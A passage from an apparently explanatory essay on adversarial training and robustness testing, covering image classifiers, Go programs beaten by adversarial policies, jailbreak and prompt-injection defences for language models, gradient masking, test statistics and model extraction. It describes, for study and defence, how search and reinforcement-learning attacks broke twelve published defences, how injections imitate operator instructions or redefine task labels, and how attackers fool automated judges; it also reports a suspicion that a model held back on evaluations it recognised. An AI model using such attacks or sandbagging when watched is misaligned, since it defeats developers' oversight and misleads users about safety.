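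A comparison of two newer networks is less favourable to adversarial training. ConvNeXt-base, adversarially trained on per-pixel changes, classifies 58.0% of pictures correctly under a per-pixel attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a larger, related network without adversarial training, scores 0.0% on the same test. Across the eight unforeseen attacks, they average 22.3% and 19.2% respectively. The networks also differ in size and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it does show that a per-pixel test is a poor guide to performance under other attacks. The adversarially trained network's scores also vary widely between attacks, with 47.9% under the wood attack and 2.5% under coloured polygons.

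### Training on every change people would not notice

Laidlaw and colleagues argued that the problem is a perturbation set that is too narrow, and that a developer should train against every change too small for a person to notice. This is the best answer to the results so far, because a wide enough set includes most attacks, even ones the developer hasn't thought of.

To do this they needed a measure of how different two pictures look. They ran both pictures through a neural network and compared the network's internal activations, rescaled and joined into one long list $\phi$:

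$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

People then saw an original and an altered picture one after the other and said whether the two were the same, which produced about 14,000 judgements. The average distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the difference. Ordinary pixel distance matched human judgement less well.

Perceptual adversarial training keeps the objective from Mądry and colleagues, but replaces the limit on how much each pixel can change with a limit on perceptual distance, allowing any picture $\tilde x$ for which $d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon$. Searching for an attack within this limit is harder because the boundary depends on a neural network, so the program can't just clip each pixel back into range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the attack's objective whenever $d(x,\tilde x)$ exceeded $\varepsilon$.

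One version measured distance with the network being trained, and the other used a separate network, AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, the first classified 21.9% of pictures correctly under all four attacks in the earlier table and the second 27.8%, though neither had trained on any of those attacks. The AlexNet version scored 64.5% against warping, better than the network trained on warping. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, with a fifth attack added, the better version classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under every attack, compared with 12.3% for training on total distance and 0.5% for per-pixel training. The protection transferred to unseen attacks, which refutes any claim that adversarial training protects only against the exact attacks used.

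But accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 94.8% to 82.4% for the first version and to 71.6% for the AlexNet version. Robustness to per-pixel changes was about 30%, compared with 49.0% for the specialist. Training takes only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training, and a quarter as long as training on all four attacks.

The strongest perceptual attack, a slower and more thorough version of the one used in training, reduced the two CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy to 2.1% and 9.8%. The networks are therefore still very weak against the full set $S$ of attacks they trained on. The warping and colour attacks fit almost entirely inside $S$, so the theory section's guarantee is that they do no more damage than the worst attack in $S$. Since that attack succeeds on over 90% of pictures, the guarantee provides very little protection. The networks' resistance to the narrower attacks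 is an experimental finding that the guarantee doesn't explain.

Perceptual training also leaves out visible changes that don't alter the right answer, such as a sticker on a road sign. Perceptual training would be hard to copy at our bank, because nobody perceives a loan application the way they perceive a photograph. The bank would need a measure of which false applications a loan officer would find plausible.

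Nie and colleagues cleaned the picture instead of hardening the classifier. Their method adds random noise to obscure the attack, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise. In their own 2022 tests, robust accuracy was 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the per-pixel, total-distance and warping attacks, and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 88.2%. They concede that the method is too slow for real-time use and can't handle changes of colour. Because the method is a separate safeguard in front of the classifier, its success wouldn't show that adversarial training is enough.

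In a 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues still listed robustness to unforeseen attacks as an open problem, with little theory to predict when robustness to one attack will carry over to others. They suggested, among other things, having a generative model learn what realistic attacks look like and training on its output. By 2026 researchers had tried this on language models.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

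In the image experiments, the test attacks make changes that training didn't allow, which could explain why the defense fails. That explanation doesn't apply to Go, because the rules limit the attacker to legal moves, and the defender could have encountered any of them in training.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent program that nevertheless beats it reliably by getting it to form a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo overestimates how safe the ring is and loses it. Amateurs can beat the opponent program, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

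*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could fix this. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or compute gradients through it. An outsider attacking a company's private model would have similar access, though the attacker in the study could make unlimited queries.

The first defence was the one KataGo's developer had adopted in December 2022, which was to start some of the games KataGo played against itself in training from positions based on the attack. These made up 0.08% of the training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program defended well against the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against the improved versions.

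The second defence alternated between training the defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, to test whether the network design caused the vulnerability.

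The attacker's win rate depends on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
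| After nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The new type of attack in the first row gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack doesn't use a ring. Training the attacker took 6% of the computing power used for the defended program. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the second one to the training data in February 2024, but the May version still lost 56% of its games to another ring attack.

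The nine-round defence gave partial protection. The final program lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker, which took less than 5% as much compute to train as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096. An owner who can run more search therefore gets some security against that attacker. However, the final attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

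The defenders learned surprisingly specific lessons. The successful ring attacks differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but Tseng and colleagues found that a human who understands the original attack can easily defend against the variants. KataGo could learn with little compute to beat each version it had seen, but it didn't generalise smoothly to the next.

The separately trained attacker needed about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor, and a very large number of games, to reach a 60% win rate at 256 visits. The owner of a private model could make this much harder by limiting queries. The attacks are still strong evidence against relying on training alone, because Go is an easy case for the defender. KataGo is far better than humans at Go, the attacker has few options, and playing well doesn't conflict with playing robustly in a game where one side's gain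 is the other's loss.

### Training language models on altered embeddings

Finding attacks is even harder with text. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so methods like GCG have to try many replacement tokens, which makes them too slow to run at every training step on a large model. Embedding-space training instead alters the embeddings, which can change smoothly, so the program can follow the gradient as PGD does.

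For a harmful request $x$, let $y$ be a harmful reply, $y_{\text{refusal}}$ a refusal and $\delta$ the change to the embeddings. The loss in the version used by Hu and colleagues is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta).$$

The attack raises this number and the training step lowers it.

The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any text that a user could type, so testing such a model with real prompts shows whether its protection transfers to a different kind of attack. It often does. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way and tested it on 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful on a request if at least one attempt produced a reply that a judge model rated harmful. GCG's success rate fell from 39% to 4%, and PAIR's fell from 30% to 13%. An attack that tries up to 1,000 versions of a request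 with scrambled letters and capitals fell from 99% to 0%.

These are large gains against attacks that never appeared in training. But an attack that used fluent prompts written by a different kind of language model still succeeded on 88% of requests.

### Two ways for training to miss an attack

Hu and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing two errors. The developer trains on a limited list of prompts and searches for the worst alteration of each one. The search may miss the worst alteration, which is an optimisation error. The list may also leave out whole kinds of prompt, which is a coverage error. Most research has gone into better searches, but Hu and colleagues argue that simple jailbreaks still work because of poor coverage.

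The embedding attack starts at a harmful English request that the developer has trained the model to refuse, then takes 20 steps in whichever direction raises the loss fastest. Nothing directs these steps towards the same request in another language or in the past tense. If the training list contains no translated or past-tense requests, the model may never learn to refuse them, and a better search around the English request wouldn't necessarily help.

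They call prompts like these data-specific, because they often draw harmful replies from many models trained on similar text. GCG's strings are model-specific, since they exploit the quirks of one network and often fail on others. Data-specific prompts are more worrying for the owner of a private model, because an attacker can develop them on a public model and use them on the private one without its weights. Hu and colleagues wrote attacks against Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, two of which had safety defences. The fluent prompts worked more often than GCG's strings.

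To fix this, Hu and colleagues generated the missing prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce a reply to a prompt but not a prompt that fits a given reply. They gave the diffusion model the opening of a harmful reply and had it fill in the prompt. For each kind of harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then ran embedding-space training on the 1,600 prompts they had kept. They call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT).

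#### What the bound guarantees

A theorem supports the method. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's average worst-case loss over the prompts that really lead to harmful replies, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\lvert R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}\rvert\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same reply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. Replacing one distribution with the other changes the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the distance. Averaging over all the harmful replies gives the bound.

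If $M$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a model with a loss of 0.2 on generated prompts has a loss of at most 0.4 on real ones. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the theorem's bound on the difference is 2, which is uninformative because two numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than that. Hu and colleagues assume a value for $\varepsilon$ rather than measuring it, which would be hard because nobody has the true distribution of prompts.

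The average loss is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Suppose only one harmful request in 10,000 is in a rare language. If a model always answered those requests, its average loss would barely rise, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could exploit it every time. The theorem limits the average loss over prompts in their natural proportions, and attackers don't choose prompts in those proportions. Hu and colleagues also trained on the 16 most effective prompts out of each 1,000. That choice is sensible in practice, but the bound doesn't directly apply to it because the theorem assumes a different distribution.

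#### Results against other training methods

Hu and colleagues compared DAT with embedding-space training on the original prompts and with three other published defences. LAT alters the model's internal activations during training instead of its embeddings. MixAT combines embedding attacks with GCG. Circuit breakers retrain the model so that its internal representations of harmful content lead to refusals. These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, in percent:

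| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled text | Repeated asking | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding-space training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
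| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

The two single-ingredient rows are the best evidence for the split between coverage and search. Embedding-space training stops all scrambled-text attacks but hardly affects diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts without the embedding attack does the reverse, allowing 23% of diffusion prompts and 88% of scrambled-text attacks to succeed. DAT combines the two methods and lowers the success rates of both attacks.

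The improvement from 77% to 36% in the last column depends entirely on the diffusion attack. On the other four attacks, DAT is no better overall than MixAT, and it does worse on GCG and PAIR. DAT was also trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that produced the diffusion attack, while the other defences were not. The training and test requests came from different collections, so DAT couldn't have just memorised the test. But the result only shows that DAT generalises to new prompts from a kind of generator it was trained on, not that it resists an unfamiliar attack.

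The five attacks do not include past-tense or translated requests, the examples that motivated the work. Broader coverage could plausibly help with such requests, but these experiments don't establish that.

DAT makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama-3-8B scored 66.0% before DAT and 46.4% after. Plain embedding-space training also lowered the score to 46.4%, so covering more prompts didn't make the problem worse. A customer of our bank who asks how criminals steal card details, so that she can protect herself, might get a refusal. Llama-3-8B's general knowledge scores barely changed, but those of a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, dropped by a few points on some tests.

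### Fine-tuning Gemini against prompt injection

Refusing is an acceptable response to a jailbreak. Prompt injection is harder to train against because the user's request is legitimate. If a customer asks the bank's assistant to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions, the assistant has to write the summary and ignore the instructions, because refusing every suspicious email would make it safe but not very useful.

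*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's work to defend Gemini, its family of private models. In the scenarios, attackers try to get private data out of the system. Google DeepMind tested a set of defences first with non-adaptive attacks and then with adaptive ones, which an attacker tailors to each defence. It also adversarially fine-tuned Gemini to improve its understanding of injected instructions, and ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5.

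The Go experiments show that fine-tuned models need to be tested with attacks trained against them. KataGo's training held up well against the original ring attack, and a replay of that attack would have suggested that the problem was solved. Tseng and colleagues found the remaining weakness only by letting the attacker train against the improved program. Testing a newer Gemini with an injection written for an older one is a similar replay.

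Google DeepMind has full internal access to Gemini, but it also tested adversarial training in combination with other defences.

### Whether larger models or more training would close the gap

Go is the strongest evidence against relying on better models to remove these failures, since KataGo was already superhuman when the attacks began to work. The December 2023 version had more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 version. At 4,096 visits, the best known ring attacks beat the May version in 47% of games and the December version in 65%. These results show that the attacker could keep up with KataGo's extra training, but not that the training made KataGo weaker, because the December attacker had also trained further.

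Results for image classifiers are mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues found that general progress in computer vision has brought at least some robustness to unforeseen attacks, even without adversarial training. In the earlier study by Kang and colleagues, pretraining a large network on about a billion images raised its score against unforeseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0. A method called AugMix, which adds variety to the training images by applying random mixtures of ordinary distortions, raised a much smaller network's score by more, from 13.2 to 23.2.

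For language models, Hu and colleagues offer only weak evidence about the effect of size. After DAT, at least one of the five attacks succeeded 36% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 18% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After plain embedding-space training, the larger model did slightly worse, at 93% compared with 88%. The two models come from different companies and differ in far more than size, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

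Varying the training prompts while keeping the model fixed had a clearer effect. The diffusion attack succeeded on 54% of requests after training with one diffusion prompt per harmful behaviour, and on 22% after training with 16. Sixteen prompts that rarely worked on the undefended model gave less protection than a single effective one.

This suggests that owners should put more effort into finding varied and effective attacks, but doing so takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and they call for more efficient ways to find them. Generating prompts with a diffusion model is one such method for text, since the generator needs no gradients from the model under attack,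 which also means that an outsider can use it.

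## Experiments on testing itself: how narrow tests hide weaknesses

Owners usually check a model trained to resist attacks by attacking it and counting the failures, but the count depends on which attacks they try. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs and tunes the method against the particular defence. The improved version of KataGo looked strong against a replay of the original ring attack but weak against opponents trained to beat it. Language models show a similar gap between static and adaptive tests.

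*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes new attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Twelve defences under new attacks

All the new attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to breaking the defence, keeps the best, and uses them to write better candidates. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

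The first was GCG, the gradient method from earlier sections. They used it against only one defence because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. Such attacks are also slow. In its standard form, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write a 20-token suffix.

Reinforcement learning needed fewer resources per attempt. A language model writes an attack, receives the defended model's reply and a score, then tries again, making up to five attempts per session. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each test case, or up to 160 attempts, and adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour attacks that had scored well. The search attack uses one language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, without changing its weights, and another to criticise and score the results. A program keeps the best in a database.

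Finally, they held a public competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed in prompt injections, watched the model's reasoning and actions as it read them, and then revised the wording.

This table gives the results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
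| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | Above 90% each |
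| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The 96% and 100% success rates are shares of test cases, not of single attempts. The attacker often failed many times on a test case before getting what he wanted.

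### The three defences trained on attacks

Circuit Breakers is a method meant to stop jailbreaks. When Nasr and colleagues tested it on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every request. Hu and colleagues had already found that GCG and PAIR seldom beat the method, but that at least one of their five attacks nearly always did. An owner who had run only GCG and PAIR would have thought the model nearly safe.

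StruQ trains a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore any instruction in the data it processes. In the test its developers designed, the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Nasr and colleagues kept that test but let their attacker add text before the data. The attacker succeeded in every case they tried, most often by imitating instructions from the system's operator.

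MetaSecAlign also targets prompt injection, but in models that act for a user. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment where a model uses tools to carry out tasks and reads text that may contain injections. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same environment. This is the cleanest comparison of the three because only the attacks changed.

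These results are bad for all three defences, but they don't refute adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They say that training has given meaningful robustness when the program searches for new attacks inside the training loop, though only against the kinds of attack it searches for. A supporter of adversarial training could fairly argue that StruQ and MetaSecAlign used a poor version of it.

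The results for Data Sentinel weaken that reply. Its detector has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and if it fails to, the system treats the text as an injection. The developers fine-tuned the detector with a minimax objective, like the formula in the first section, so that it would react to attacks adapted to it. They reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues' attacker got past it every time, while also making the main model do a different task with over 80% accuracy. One successful injection redefined the model's labels without telling it to drop its task, so that an assessment of a text's mood became a judgement about spam. The training attacks apparently contained nothing close enough to this, which is the coverage error that Hu and colleagues describe.

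### What the retests leave open

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker can break each defence, not how hard it is. They assumed large computing budgets and gave the search attack the detectors' confidence scores, which a real system might hide. Difficulty also matters to our bank, since an attack that needs 160 tries on one customer's email may cost more than it earns. The success rates are therefore evidence that a well-equipped team can find working attacks, but they don't predict how often criminals will succeed.

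The figures also can't be used to rank the defences. The team tested each defence on a different benchmark, using the attack it thought most likely to work, so PIGuard's 71% and MetaSecAlign's 96% aren't directly comparable. For the main results, the team attacked each defence in isolation. A system with several safeguards might do better, but only tests of whole systems can show whether it does.

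The human results have a similar limitation because they are collective. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%, but the 100% means that at least one participant beat each challenge. Hundreds of people have many more ideas between them than one program, and they produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A popular product also faces many attackers, so the group result is closer to its situation.

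An automated judge can also distort a test. Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so they often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues found that these judges are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so an attacking program may learn to fool the judge instead of the defence. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. The opposite error is more dangerous for the model's owner, because a judge that misses real failures makes the model appear safer than it is.

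A judge also determines what a test measures. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that most automated attackers learn from judges built to recognise offensive or criminal content. Such judges are trained on few examples of a model writing malware or sending private data to a stranger, so the attacker gets little reward for finding those failures. An attacker could even score well by learning to produce only profanity.

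Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacking model on descriptions of what the attack should achieve. For each goal, a large language model wrote examples, ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme. They then tested the attacker on new goals, with detectors that were not used in its training. It did better than the same model without this training on both the old and new goals. An owner can use a tool like this to test for failures beyond those they already have in mind, but somebody still has to name the goal.

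### Training that hides attacks

A test can also fail because of gradient masking, which happens when training makes attacks hard to find without removing them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic case.

At the time, researchers who wanted to train large image networks on attacks couldn't afford dozens of gradient calculations per picture. They used a one-step attack, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that seems to raise the loss. The weights can then reduce the training loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no allowed change causes a high loss. Or it can change its loss surface so that the one-step attack goes the wrong way:

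$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{one-step}}),\,y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Adversarial training can push the loss it measures to nearly zero while a better attacker can still cause a high loss.

Suppose an applicant to our bank who will default can misstate his income by up to 20,000. The model's error grows steadily as his stated income rises, except within 100 of the true figure, where it falls slightly. The one-step attack follows the slope at the true figure, so it *lowers* his income by 20,000. This makes him look like a worse risk, so the model correctly predicts default and the training program records that the model withstood the attack. But the real applicant overstates his income by 20,000 and gets the loan.

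Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in Inception v3, a network that other researchers had trained against a one-step attack on ImageNet. They compared the loss from the one-step attack with the highest loss they could reach in several steps. The one-step attack reached 19% of that loss on an ordinary copy of the network and only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The directions of the two attacks were also less similar after training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The gradients were larger after training, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss surface had not simply flattened, but they pointed in directions that were of little use to the attack.

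An attacker can easily escape the misleading region by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. For our defaulter, a random change of 3,000 is enough to reveal the true slope. Tramèr and colleagues found that this worked much better than the plain one-step attack with the same total allowance. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, also starts from a random point and takes many steps, so a misleading gradient near the original input is much less likely to throw it off.

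Gradient masking matters particularly to the owner of a private model because it disrupts only attackers who use the model's own gradients. The researchers who adversarially trained Inception v3 knew that multi-step attacks could beat it. But such attacks seldom transferred from one network to another, so they concluded that the model should withstand outsiders who lacked its weights. Tramèr and colleagues showed that images altered to fool an ordinary, undefended network often fooled the adversarially trained one too. An outsider can make such images without access to the private model.

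"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" proposed taking some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model in training can't distort. Its best network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which contestants attacked it without access to its weights. A note added to the paper in April 2020 reported that a newer, stronger transfer attack had cut the accuracy of its most robust ImageNet network, which had not changed, to 22%, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. The note also said that multi-step adversarial training had overtaken the paper's method and become the leading defense against a fixed type of perturbation, whether or not the attacker has access to the weights.

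The history of gradient masking is evidence both for and against adversarial training. Researchers found that one-step training had failed, and replaced it, because people kept attacking the trained models in new ways. Nasr and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for the rule that emerged from this period, that a robustness claim is convincing only if strong adaptive attackers have tried to refute it. Nasr and colleagues think that language model researchers have largely forgotten this rule, and that their testing is now worse than the testing of image models was ten years ago.

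### What a clean result proves

Suppose the bank sends its assistant 300 emails with hidden instructions, and the assistant ignores all of them. Let $p$ be the chance that a random injection of this kind succeeds. The chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. We look for the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

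The bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other test sizes, it can approximate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean tests.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each try has an independent 1% chance, then 100 tries succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Here is the same calculation for larger and smaller tests:

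| Clean tests | Highest failure rate consistent with them | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

Even if a tester finds no failures, an attacker who makes the same number of independent tries could still have a 95% chance of success, however many tests that was. To keep that chance to 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many clean tests as the attacker has tries. A bank with a few testers can't run enough tests by hand to cover thousands of fraudsters, but it can automate the tests and limit how often each customer may try.

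The 1% limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of injection that the bank sampled. If the bank drew its 300 test emails from ordinary traffic, and one email in 10,000 is in some rare language, there is a 3% chance that the test included any of those. The model could fail on every email in that language and still pass. The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 emails are small variations on six templates, the bank has run closer to six tests, and six clean tests only show that the failure rate is below 39%. And if the judge detects only half of the successful attacks, the 1% limit becomes 2%.

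Real attackers don't make independent tries either. Repeating a refused prompt may never work, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts, as the search attack did.

Even published results usually show some attacks succeeding. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, a real improvement over 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try has an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If instead a particular 8.5% of the prompts always work, an attacker needs to find only one and can share it.

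### Testing a model that its owner keeps private

Outside testers of a private model usually have no more access than an attacker. They see its replies, and perhaps its scores, but not its weights.

Secrecy does make attacks harder, and the MELON result gives a rough idea of how much. MELON runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injection. Attackers who knew nothing about this method still succeeded 76% of the time. Those who knew exactly how it works succeeded 95% of the time, because they could write injections that cancelled themselves during a summary.

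The same secrecy hampers honest testers. Tramèr and colleagues needed gradients to measure how misleading Inception v3's loss surface had become. A tester without them could have shown that transferred attacks work, but not why, and if the attacks had failed, he couldn't have told a robust model from one whose weaknesses were hidden. A criminal can also keep attacking a bank's model for as long as it is in use, while a hired tester might have two weeks and a query limit. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers full details of the defences, and advise academics to publish their code so that anyone can attack it. The owner of a private model can share those details with testers but has good reason to resist publishing the code.

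Publishing only some test results can also mislead the public. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1% and the bank commissions five tests of 100 emails each. Each test has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the chance that at least one of the five finds none is about 90%. If the bank publishes only that test, its report may be entirely accurate but will still mislead readers. A clean result from a private owner is much stronger evidence if the owner announced in advance how many tests there would be and promised to publish them all.

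Several independent testers are also better than one, because their results can disagree. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the newsletter thezvi reviewed its published safety results. OpenAI's own tests of biological capabilities showed little progress over the previous model, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. These tests measured the model's capabilities, not its resistance to attack, but a single evaluator with a single set of tasks could misjudge either.

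#### The owner's reasons for restricting access

Owners restrict access partly to avoid bad news and partly because testing a model produces the replies someone would need to copy it. The reinforcement-learning attack makes 160 attempts per case, so a test of 100 cases produces 16,000 replies. At the bank, these would be 16,000 applications, each with the model's score, which a dishonest tester could use to train a surrogate.

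The feedback that helps people test a language model effectively includes information that its owner is trying to protect. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition could watch the model's reasoning as it handled each injection, which helped them see what had gone wrong. But OpenAI considers reasoning traces especially valuable to anyone training a copy, because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. It also worries that a copy would have the original's skills in areas such as hacking without its safeguards.

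Testers also produce working attacks, and these can leak. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods. They published them because they thought it would be worse for people to keep deploying defences that only look robust.

These are good reasons to choose testers carefully, but weaker reasons to have none. The owner could let a few outsiders run strong attacks on his own computers, where they can use the weights and read the traces without taking either away. He could also withhold the traces and return only a score for each attempt, which reveals less but weakens the test. If he refuses outsiders any serious access, he can't reasonably offer the absence of successful attacks as evidence of robustness.

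### Results that expire

A test result applies to one version of a model. When the owner retrains it, even for unrelated reasons, the weights change and the old result may no longer hold.

In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It credited new training techniques and based the comparison on offline tests and on jailbreak attempts by its own staff and outsiders. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, has separate sections for static jailbreaks and for jailbreaks spread over several turns. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. As thezvi quotes it, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests both models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

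That statement shows that newer and more capable models can be easier to jailbreak in some respects, even when the developer has just invested heavily in preventing this. It doesn't give the size of the drop in robustness, its cause or the earlier model used for comparison, so it can't show that robustness usually declines with retraining. OpenAI found the problem because it tested again, and it deserves credit for publishing it. According to thezvi, the change in refusals only partly made up for the regression.

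In contrast, resistance to the extraction of reasoning traces improved. In OpenAI's internal adaptive tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Anyone who looked only at this result would have judged the new release safer overall and missed the jailbreaks.

Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the same system card. If a model refuses more carefully when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation, its score will overstate how safely it behaves with customers. Thezvi suspects that the model's results on the biology tests were low for a similar reason, because it held back when it detected an evaluation. This guess fits the data, but nobody has confirmed it. The possibility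 still gives testers a reason to make their prompts look like ordinary use, which is easier for an owner with real customer traffic than for an outsider.

Repeating the old list of attacks after each update will catch some regressions, but it is still a static test. The owner also has to tune new attacks to the new version. If our bank retrains its model every quarter, deploys each version immediately and needs six weeks for a proper adaptive test, it will spend nearly half the year using a model it hasn't finished testing.

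## Extraction experiments: what queries reveal about a private model

A dishonest tester with 16,000 of the bank's scores could train a surrogate model, but an outsider with only a few scores may do better by calculating the original model's weights. The number of queries an attacker needs depends on the kind of model and on what he wants from it.

He may want the parameters themselves. He may be content with a copy that does the same job well, which is what a rival lender would want. Or he may need a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call success at the job accuracy and agreement with the original fidelity. For a private model $f$, a copy $\hat f$, and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$:

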